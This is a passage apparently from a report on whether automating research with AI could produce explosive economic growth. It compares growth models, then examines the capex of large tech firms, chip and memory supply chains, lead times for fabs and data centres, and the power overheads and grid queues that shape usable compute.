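| Share with unlimited output | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
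|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.78 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Since retraining takes time, the lower figures are more plausible for the first years and the higher ones over decades. Either way, the ceiling rises steeply as automation nears completion and disappears when machines can do every task.

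### The last few per cent

In one of three possible long-run outcomes that Jones and Tonetti describe, 5 per cent of tasks always need people, perhaps including caring for a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten. Output then rises to a much higher level, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In another outcome, machines take over every task by some date. Output then depends only on capital. Because part of that output becomes more capital, and the capital keeps improving, growth explodes.

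In the third case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti found examples of both steady and explosive growth in this case, depending on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated.

To put dates on this, they built a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving as they have across US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. They caution that these numbers are preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper showing that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

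The paper's historical analysis suggests that productivity growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. The same weak links would have kept limiting the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

That estimate depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated in each period. They calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The direction of the argument may well be right, but the dates in the simulations can't be much more reliable than this input.

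### Research as a set of tasks

Research has slow tasks of its own, like the laboratory test in the ten-day project. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much they limit a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Wages account for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, from computers to particle accelerators, for roughly a third. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive equipment would make research 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace an accelerator, and if it can do only half of what the equipment does, even infinite intelligence would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

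The gains get much larger when AI also takes over the researchers' tasks. If infinitely capable AI did everything the equipment now does and a quarter of the researchers' tasks, research would go four times as fast. If it did half of their tasks, research would go nine times as fast, and at 90 per cent, 225 times as fast.

Jones sets a tenfold speed-up as his threshold for "transformative" AI. Reaching it requires automating slightly more than half of the human tasks, and below that point no amount of intelligence is enough. Once AI does 80 per cent of them, it only needs to be about ten times as productive as today's research machines. For a laboratory in this range, getting AI to do one more kind of task can be worth more than making it far better at the tasks it already does.

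The value of 0.5 has some empirical support. In an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that the inputs were complements in all of them, with a typical elasticity of about 0.5. But the study compared different combinations of people, so applying its result to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

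He expects the limits to differ by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so very capable AI might speed them up enormously. Drug development, however, depends on experiments in cells, animals and people, which take time. This matters for AI progress because software research looks like one of the easier fields to speed up, except that its experiments need compute.

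### A network of research sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, several research sectors help each other, so progress in one can offset diminishing returns in another. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) is a set of slides that builds up an earlier version of the model one loop at a time.

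If AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets the chips do twice as much research. Let r be the number of further efficiency doublings that a doubling of research effort eventually brings. Because ideas get harder to find, r might be above or below one.

Suppose that r is 1.3, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of work, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling then takes about 15 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into less than seven years. Economists call this a singularity in such a model. If r is 0.825 instead, each doubling takes about 16 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows down.

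The slides cite 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, so the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives around a 50 per cent chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration.

Hardware research adds a second sector to the model. AI labour equals software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip. In the resulting technological loop, better software provides more AI labour for chip design, and better chips provide more for software research.

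The economic loop resembles the one in *GATE*, where higher output pays for more chips, other capital and research, though here the share of output invested is fixed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how strong this loop can be. In its model, automating enough of goods production leads to explosive growth by itself, because machines, unlike human workers, can be accumulated.

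### Adding up the loops

Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The 2025 slides write this as a sum:

f_S·r_S + f_h·r_h + f_A·r_A/(1 − β) + f_Y·α/(1 − β) > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does in a sector: software research (S), hardware research (h), other research (A) and the production of goods and services (Y). Each r is the return to research in that sector. The last two terms also contain α and β, the shares of income that go to labour and capital, because progress there feeds back through investment. With the slides' rough estimates, the condition becomes

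f_S + 5·f_h + 0.5·f_A + f_Y > 1

Hardware has a weight of five, about the same return to research as in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The 2026 paper considers a world in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere. Using the weights from the slides, the sum would be:

| Sector | Weight | Share done by AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
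| Hardware research | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Production | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Total | | | 1.325 |

The total is comfortably above the threshold. Using the lower Stockfish estimate reduces it to 1.15, which still passes, but without the contribution from hardware research that figure would be only 0.9. A small amount of automation in chip research can therefore determine whether the total passes the threshold.

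In the 2026 paper, a simple simulation of this scenario, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

### The speed of automation against the abundance of AI

The two theories meet at that last condition. Like Hoffman's formula, the one in the slides assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, but between people and AI. It would predict an explosion even if AI did only a little over 13 per cent of the work in every sector. If people and AI are complements, it is much harder to stay above the threshold.

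This follows from another result in Benjamin Jones's model. When machines get slightly better, research speeds up in proportion to the machines' share of spending. When tasks are complements, that share falls as AI gets cheaper and more plentiful, just as design became a tiny part of the cost of a kitchen. The share rises again when AI takes over more tasks.

Suppose AI and people each do half of the tasks in software research, with equal amounts of work and a σ of 0.5. AI labour then starts to multiply while the number of people stays the same. If AI spreads itself evenly over its tasks, and people do the same over theirs, the shares change as follows:

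| Amount of AI labour | AI's share of spending if it keeps half of the tasks | Tasks AI must do to keep its share at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% | 76% |
| 100 times | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 97% |

If AI continues to do half of the tasks, the feedback loop almost disappears by the time AI labour has grown a hundredfold. To keep the loop at its original strength, the share of tasks left to people must fall to about a third of its previous level with every tenfold increase in AI labour, from 24 per cent to 9 and then to 3.

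Jones and Tonetti obtained estimates from ChatGPT that the share of tasks left to people in US private business fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023. That is also a fall to about a third, but it took 73 years. If AI labour in a company grows tenfold every year or two, automation of its research would have to proceed dozens of times faster than automation did in US business. This may be possible, since a company can change its own research methods much faster than an economy can replace its factories, but past automation gives little reason to assume it.

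The Gradient quotes the economist Matt Clancy's view that partial automation of invention brings "no acceleration at all". This fits the table if the automated share stays fixed. Davidson and colleagues let that share rise, so their result doesn't contradict Clancy's view.

The two sides disagree less about the returns to research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling research effort eventually leads to about 1.4 doublings in machine productivity if the future resembles past private business, and 3.3 if it resembles the computer industry. Both figures fall between the slides' values of roughly one for software and five for hardware. So most of the gap between 2.5 per cent growth in 2075 and a singularity within six years must come from how easily AI can replace people and how soon it takes over the remaining tasks.

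They also concern different outcomes. Kindergartens and care homes could depend on people forever without slowing software research. They would limit GDP, and with it the money in the economic loop, while the technological loop continued. Charles Jones adds that weak links may not limit harm in the same way. Production requires every link to work, but someone who wants to cause damage, for example by hacking the financial system, may only need to break one.

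### What the equations need from outside

None of these models can determine its own elasticity of substitution, σ. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and no workers move to other kinds of work, making cognitive work unlimited raises output by 19 per cent with σ at 0.3, but more than triples it with σ at 0.75. Economists estimate σ from ordinary variation in inputs, and those estimates may not hold if an economy has a thousand times more of one kind of labour than of another, which has never happened.

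We also can't tell from past data whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti's model fits the same history whether 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated or all of them eventually can, but its forecasts for the two cases are very different.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives its own condition for acceleration in AI research, proposes gathering measurements through surveys and field experiments inside AI companies. It also lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still have to measure. This gap is serious because the estimates of r come from periods when research effort grew gradually, while the forecasts concern a sudden, large increase in AI labour.

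The equations also leave out delays. In the 2025 slides, money becomes chips as soon as someone spends it, but a chip factory takes about two years to build. The loops could be strong enough to pass the threshold and still run slowly, especially those that depend on new hardware.

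## What accounts and supply records show about turning money into chips

Chip buyers pay and then wait in a queue, a delay that growth equations leave out. Company accounts show part of this process. Large technology firms publish their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, and chip makers disclose some information about their orders and output. But these records measure dollars more often than chips, and dollars are a poor measure of quantity when prices are rising.

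### Four companies and their cash

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are among the largest buyers of AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion because outside firms delivered capacity late, so waits for buildings and equipment are delaying at least some of the spending.

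A Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), puts the four companies' spending on property and equipment at $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald's total for the 2026 period is higher, at over $515 billion, probably because he also counts leased equipment. According to the tally, the cash that the companies' businesses bring in grew by only 24 per cent, to $498 billion. The companies put almost all of that cash into property and equipment, compared with about 64 per cent in the same months of 2025.

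They found some of the extra money by giving less to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in 2026. They can make that cut only once, so further growth in spending has to come from higher earnings, savings or outside investors. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capex by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash their operations would generate.

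Alphabet is still far from running out of cash. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports third-quarter capex of $51.4 billion and operating cash of $42.3 billion, a shortfall of $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine accounted for more than half of the shortfall. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the same quarter, over four times the shortfall, and finished with $265.1 billion in cash and securities.

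A company's cash is a better guide than its profit to what it can afford. Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion for the second quarter, but Fortune (2026) reports that 69 per cent of it came from paper gains on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet can't spend those gains on chips unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

The companies that develop the leading models publish much less. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030. Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 at a little over $20 billion. If the $750 billion covers the five years from 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 77 per cent a year to match it over that period, even if OpenAI had no other costs. That is slower than the tripling Friar reports. But at 77 per cent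 growth, revenue would be only about $35 billion in 2026, while spending on computing power would average $150 billion a year. Unless OpenAI can put off most of that spending, investors, lenders or suppliers will have to cover the difference for some time.

### Promises that capex leaves out

Capex covers what a company has already bought. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists another $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. At Alphabet's 2026 rate of capex, that would take more than four and a half years to spend. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that haven't started yet.

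The filing lists a further $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, which are promises to pay for other companies' data centres and power equipment if, for example, a tenant stops paying rent. They help a builder borrow, because the bank is then lending against Alphabet's credit. They cost Alphabet little while business is good, but many could come due together if demand for AI fell, and spare computing capacity would then be hard to rent to anyone else. Alphabet (2026) warns in its previous quarterly filing of "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

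Some construction hardly appears in the buyer's capex. Fitzgerald describes two Meta projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is putting up 20 per cent of the money, and other investors are providing the rest, almost $33 billion. Meta will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

### Signs of strain in November 2026

Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive described a weakness in the hardware boom at an event on 16 November, saying that many suppliers are planning around the same few buyers. Suppose AI developers plan to buy a million accelerators (processors built for AI) next year, and three chip makers each expect to sell them half a million. If all three build enough capacity to meet those expectations, a third of it will have no buyer, even if the developers buy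 as many as they planned.

Such an overlap can exist alongside a shortage, because suppliers that respond to the shortage now are adding capacity that won't be ready for two or more years. A glut would make chips cheaper for buyers such as OpenAI, so Altman's warning at least doesn't serve the company's most obvious interest. But he gave no figures for how much the suppliers' plans overlap, and outsiders can't work it out from the accounts, since few chip makers say how much of their expected revenue depends on each customer.

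The cost of debt is easier to see in the accounts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million (CoreWeave, 2026). Its net interest bill was $846 million, about four times its operating income, and it lost $709 million. A year earlier, interest was about six times operating income, but the dollar gap between them has more than doubled since then. The company expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter (dpa-AFX, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026).

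CoreWeave doesn't seem to lack customers. It had $132.5 billion of signed or expected contract revenue at the end of September, and Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying it could sell all its capacity immediately. Yet its finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. CoreWeave owes about $47 billion, so each extra percentage point of interest would cost it about $470 million a year once it had refinanced all its debt. Its obstacle in this quarter was the cost of borrowing, rather than the late construction that held Microsoft back.

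CoreWeave expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. Sales figures are harder to interpret when suppliers finance their customers. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a cloud company and the cloud company spends it all on the maker's chips, the maker reports $10 billion of sales before anyone outside the two companies has paid for anything. The chips still add to computing capacity, but the sale is weak evidence that people want to pay for AI.

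It is hard to say how common this is. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, cites unattributed estimates that growing AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year. The one visible example in Alphabet's accounts is a $16.8 billion contract, noted by Rijo, with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. That is only 3 per cent of the $567.7 billion that Alphabet expects from its signed contracts.

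Fakti.bg also reports that net debt at IREN, another company that sells AI computing, grew from $216 million to $4.43 billion. The same article misprints CoreWeave's loss as $709 billion, so the IREN figures need checking against the company's accounts. If they are correct, IREN's debt has grown about twentyfold but is less than a tenth of CoreWeave's.

### From wafer to rack

An accelerator such as Nvidia's Rubin starts as a pattern on a silicon wafer. A lithography machine shines extreme ultraviolet light onto a mask and projects a shrunken image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The chip factory, or fab, repeats this with other steps to build up the circuits in layers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, and Epoch AI puts the delivery time for its equipment at 12 to 18 months. The fab then has to install the machines and raise its yield, the share of chips that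 work, so adding capacity to an existing fab takes about two years in total.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors. A standard wafer fits about sixty chips the size of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, which would take roughly 17,000 to 33,000 wafers before allowing for faulty chips. Output has grown since. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

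The processor then goes to packaging, where TSMC mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. The short distance lets data move quickly between memory and processor. Packaging doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines, so a packaging line should be easier to add than a fab. But every accelerator needs a processor, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If TSMC has processors for 100 accelerators, packaging for 80 and memory for 60, it can finish only 60.

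HBM comes from just three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A Rubin processor carries up to 288 gigabytes of it. Server makers then fit 72 of these processors into one rack, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), network links and cooling.

Even ordinary parts such as CPUs can run short. Sims (2026), in *It's not just memory anymore*, reports that data centres were buying so many CPUs in early 2026 that one server manufacturer's lead time went from two weeks to several months. AMD, one of the two main makers of CPUs, doesn't own fabs and has to compete with other chip designers for production. More orders for AI accelerators can therefore make it harder to get the CPUs that go in the same rack.

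### Why one bit of HBM displaces three bits of ordinary memory

HBM and conventional memory are made in the same kind of factory, so a maker that produces more of one has less capacity for the other. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that each bit of HBM takes up the capacity for about three bits of the conventional memory in laptops and phones.

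Micron makes HBM by stacking 12 to 16 layers of memory into a cube. The tiny vertical wires that connect the layers take up silicon that could otherwise store data, and a fault in one layer can spoil the whole stack. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM needs twice as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory and that each layer has a 97 per cent chance of surviving the stacking. Then about 69 per cent of 12-layer stacks work (0.97¹²), and each usable bit takes about 2.9 times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary memory (2/0.69). With 16 layers, only 61 per cent of stacks work and the ratio rises to about 3.3.

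If each gigabyte of HBM takes the production capacity of three gigabytes of ordinary memory, the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a full 72-processor Rubin rack displace about 62 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for almost 3,900 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Shifting production to HBM therefore reduces total memory output. If makers move 30 per cent of their capacity to HBM, they lose 30 per cent of their ordinary output and produce HBM equal to only 10 per cent of it, so the total falls by a fifth.

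### The memory shortage and its possible end

By January 2026, memory makers couldn't keep up with demand, and SK Hynix and Micron had already sold everything they would produce that year. Sharma cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the average price of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, would rise 50 to 55 per cent in one quarter. At those prices, a fixed budget would buy about a third less memory.

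The price rise mostly moved memory from consumer electronics makers to AI companies. Memory makes up about 20 per cent of a laptop's hardware cost, so a 50 per cent rise in memory prices makes the laptop about 10 per cent more expensive to build, which matters a great deal to sellers of cheap laptops. Sharma notes that AI customers care less about price, and memory makers serve them first. Micron closed its consumer memory business, and Valve delayed a small gaming computer. AI companies can keep growing this way, at higher prices, only until there is little production for other buyers left to displace.

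Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. Micron is building fabs in Idaho and New York and expects production from 2027 onwards, though supply could take much longer to catch up with demand. Sims reports that other manufacturers think the shortage could last into 2030. Fakti.bg reports that in November 2026 Micron had contracts for more than 75 per cent of its deliveries in the 2027 financial year and wouldn't say when supply and demand would balance. Memory makers know the most about their own construction plans, but their forecasts aren't neutral because the companies gain from high prices.

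### How lead times grow with the size of an order

A small buyer can avoid most of these queues by renting. Epoch AI estimated how the lead time, the delay between committing money and being able to use what it buys, grows with a laboratory's investment in compute:

| What the buyer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
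| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimated time to build a new fab is about twice the construction time that *GATE* uses. Epoch AI adds time for permits and other preparation, which may depend on politics as much as engineering. US environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

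Individual projects can be much faster or slower. The AI company xAI finished Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion data centre, with a planned power capacity above 1.5 gigawatts, could take four to five years. The largest sites also need new power plants or grid connections, which have their own delays.

### What a cluster ten times larger requires

From the first row of the table to the last, investment grows ten-thousandfold and the lead time rises from zero to about 4.5 years, so each tenfold increase adds a little over a year on average. Going from a $3 billion cluster to a $30 billion one adds about a year, but going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds about two, because existing fabs may no longer be able to supply enough chips. Epoch AI rounds the average to a year per tenfold increase, though elsewhere in the same article it gives eight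 months and accepts that four months is plausible.

The effect on growth depends on whether buyers wait for results from one cluster before ordering the next. Suppose a company with a $3 billion cluster orders one for $30 billion, which takes two and a half years. If it waits until that is running to order one for $300 billion, which takes another four and a half years, it has the largest cluster after seven years. If it orders both immediately, it has the largest in four and a half years, but it has to commit $300 billion before the $30 billion cluster has earned anything.

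Epoch AI expects investors to be cautious and increase spending one step at a time. When OpenAI had a little over $15 billion of compute and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, extrapolating the trend gave it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted for longer lead times and moved the date to about 2035. It advised against applying this adjustment directly to training runs, because a laboratory can keep those growing for a year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

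Alphabet's $924 billion of commitments suggest that at least one large buyer is not waiting to see the returns from each stage. But Alphabet has a profitable advertising business to fall back on. CoreWeave has much less freedom to order years ahead because it needs lenders or prepaying customers to fund most of its expansion.

### Chip sales that double every nine months

Despite these delays, the supply of computing power has grown quickly. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports a January estimate by Epoch AI that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that newly added capacity had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year.

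The two estimates are consistent because the seven-month figure includes 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in a year as the H100 went on sale. Growth then slowed to the current rate. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks they may reflect a pause between chip generations, since the data did not yet include any sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

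So the slowdown that Epoch AI expected from longer lead times is not clearly visible yet. One reason may be that companies such as OpenAI commit money years in advance. The next table shows what multiple of current output the industry would have to plan for, depending on how long new capacity takes to arrive.

| Lead time | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
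| 1.5 years | 4 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 6 times | 11 times |
| 4.5 years | 64 times | 210 times |

A company upgrading an existing fab has to anticipate a market about six times larger, which takes confidence but isn't absurd, while a company building a new fab would have to anticipate a market 64 times larger. These multiples refer to computing power, so the number of chips can grow more slowly as each chip improves. If each year's chips were 1.4 times as powerful as the last (again, an illustrative number), the number of chips would need to grow only about 14-fold in 4.5 years. That is still a huge bet for a company that, as Altman warned, could be left with empty factories.

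The industry may already need those new fabs. In Epoch AI's table, they become necessary when a single laboratory invests $300 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together plan to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, and Alphabet puts about 65 per cent of its technical investment into servers and networks. If the others do the same, the four would buy well over $300 billion of hardware that year, though some of those servers would not be used for AI.

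Buyers face a similar problem with data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. At that rate, a company that takes one to two years to build a match for today's leading system will finish when the new leader is about 2.5 to 6 times as powerful.

### More spending or more chips

Spending can rise because buyers get more chips, better chips or the same chips at a higher price, and capex figures combine all three. Comparing the number of chips shipped with their total computing power separates the first two. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 per cent and their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 1.2 times as powerful.

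A similar calculation can be made roughly for the whole market. Capex at the four large companies grew 1.84-fold in a year, while the total computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 36 per cent more computing power per dollar, which is between Rahman's 30 per cent and the newer estimate of 49 per cent. This suggests that higher prices for memory and other parts have not cancelled out the gains from better chips. But the capex figure covers only four companies and includes spending on things like offices and warehouses, so the close match may be partly luck.

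Chip rental prices have risen. CoreWeave says that rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips, which include the A100 and H100, went up by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter, so a customer who renewed at those rates paid that much more for the same computing. CoreWeave's revenue rose by at least 37 per cent in the quarter, but its active power capacity by only about 13 per cent. Higher rents may explain part of the difference, but so might newer chips that do more computing per watt, or sites that opened late in the previous quarter and earned their first full quarter's rent in this one.

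Rising rents also affect how profitable the chips look. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, so its accounts would show a $30,000 chip costing $5,000 a year. At *GATE*'s depreciation rate of 30 per cent a year, the chip would keep only about a third of its usefulness after three years. If Alphabet had to replace it then, the true cost would be $10,000 a year. Six years seems reasonable while people compete to rent old chips, but it might not once the shortage ends.

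Chip counts avoid some of these problems, but they partly depend on the same accounts. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a dataset of shipments and computing capacity across the major chip companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the estimates combine company statements about revenue and volumes with analysts' estimates and media reports. Where the researchers know a company's revenue but not how many chips it sold, they have to assume a price. If they assume $30,000 and customers paid $36,000, their count is 20 per cent too high. The count also includes a chip once it is sold or shipped, even if it then spends months in a warehouse because the data centre has no power.

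## What engineering data show about turning chips into usable compute

To do useful computation, a chip needs a building with power and cooling, fast links to other chips, and software that keeps it busy. Each of these uses some of the site's electricity or the chip's time, and the losses compound.

### From a site's megawatts to useful operations

Colossus 2, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, is a well-documented example. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment, at 946 megawatts (MW). The estimate draws on a company filing that describes about 440,000 Nvidia processors.

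The whole site needs more than 946 MW, because cooling, lighting and electrical losses also take power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to get a site's peak demand, or by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon. The computing equipment also includes more than AI processors. Using overheads that Epoch AI worked out from Nvidia's specifications, the power divides up roughly as follows:

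| Where the power goes | Overhead at this step | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | | 1,324 MW |
| Computing equipment | 1.4, for cooling and electrical losses | 946 MW |
| Servers | 1.14, for network switches and management computers | 830 MW |
| AI processors | 1.53, for CPUs and links inside each server | 542 MW |

The processors therefore get about 41 per cent of the electricity, or some 1,230 watts each. In theory they can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, or 6.9 × 10²⁸ a year. These numbers are less precise than the 16-bit numbers used in older training runs, but faster to process. At 40 per cent utilisation, the processors perform 2.8 × 10²⁸ useful operations a year.

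The 40 per cent figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that the run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days on 16,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, the chips could have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

Small improvements at several steps add up quickly. If the owner of Colossus 2 lowered the first overhead from 1.4 to 1.2, the same electricity supply could run 17 per cent more processors. Raising utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent would let each processor do 25 per cent more useful work. Together, the two changes would raise the site's output by 46 per cent without more electricity.

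### Sites the size of a city

Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site. In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, third, with 824 MW, slightly more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. The order could easily be wrong, since only about 80 per cent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Abilene figure also assumes that the last two of eight buildings opened around 1 November. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that Oracle, one of the companies behind the campus, hasn't confirmed this.

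Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Together these rates imply that computing per watt rises about 43 per cent a year, close to the 40 per cent annual improvement that Epoch AI finds in AI hardware.

The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,500 MW by then. The gap may be an early sign of a slowdown, but Epoch AI only lists sites where construction has started, and a site not yet started could still catch up with the trend. At Colossus 2, xAI went from clearing the land to 946 MW in less than 16 months.

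### Queues for wires and turbines

A conventional grid connection can take much longer than that. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) explains that grid operators first simulate how each new connection would change power flows at peak demand, then work out which lines and substations need upgrading. They take requests in order of arrival. If one applicant drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate queue with similar problems.

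The length of a connection queue is a poor measure of demand. Developers ask for connections in several places and keep the best offer, and the longer they expect to wait, the more requests they make. Works in Progress reports that applicants have withdrawn 72 per cent of the connection requests made since 2000. In Texas, large users waiting to join ERCOT's grid have asked for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record demand. That is also about 16 times the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates would power all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold as of 2025. Kern quotes the head of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

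Power equipment also has long lead times. In 2024, Epoch AI found that transformers could take up to two years to arrive and that new transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 36 to 48 months from order to operation for a large, efficient gas plant, and 18 to 24 months for smaller turbines based on jet engines. The smaller turbines can cost over 50 per cent more, but an AI company may be willing to pay that to start two years earlier.

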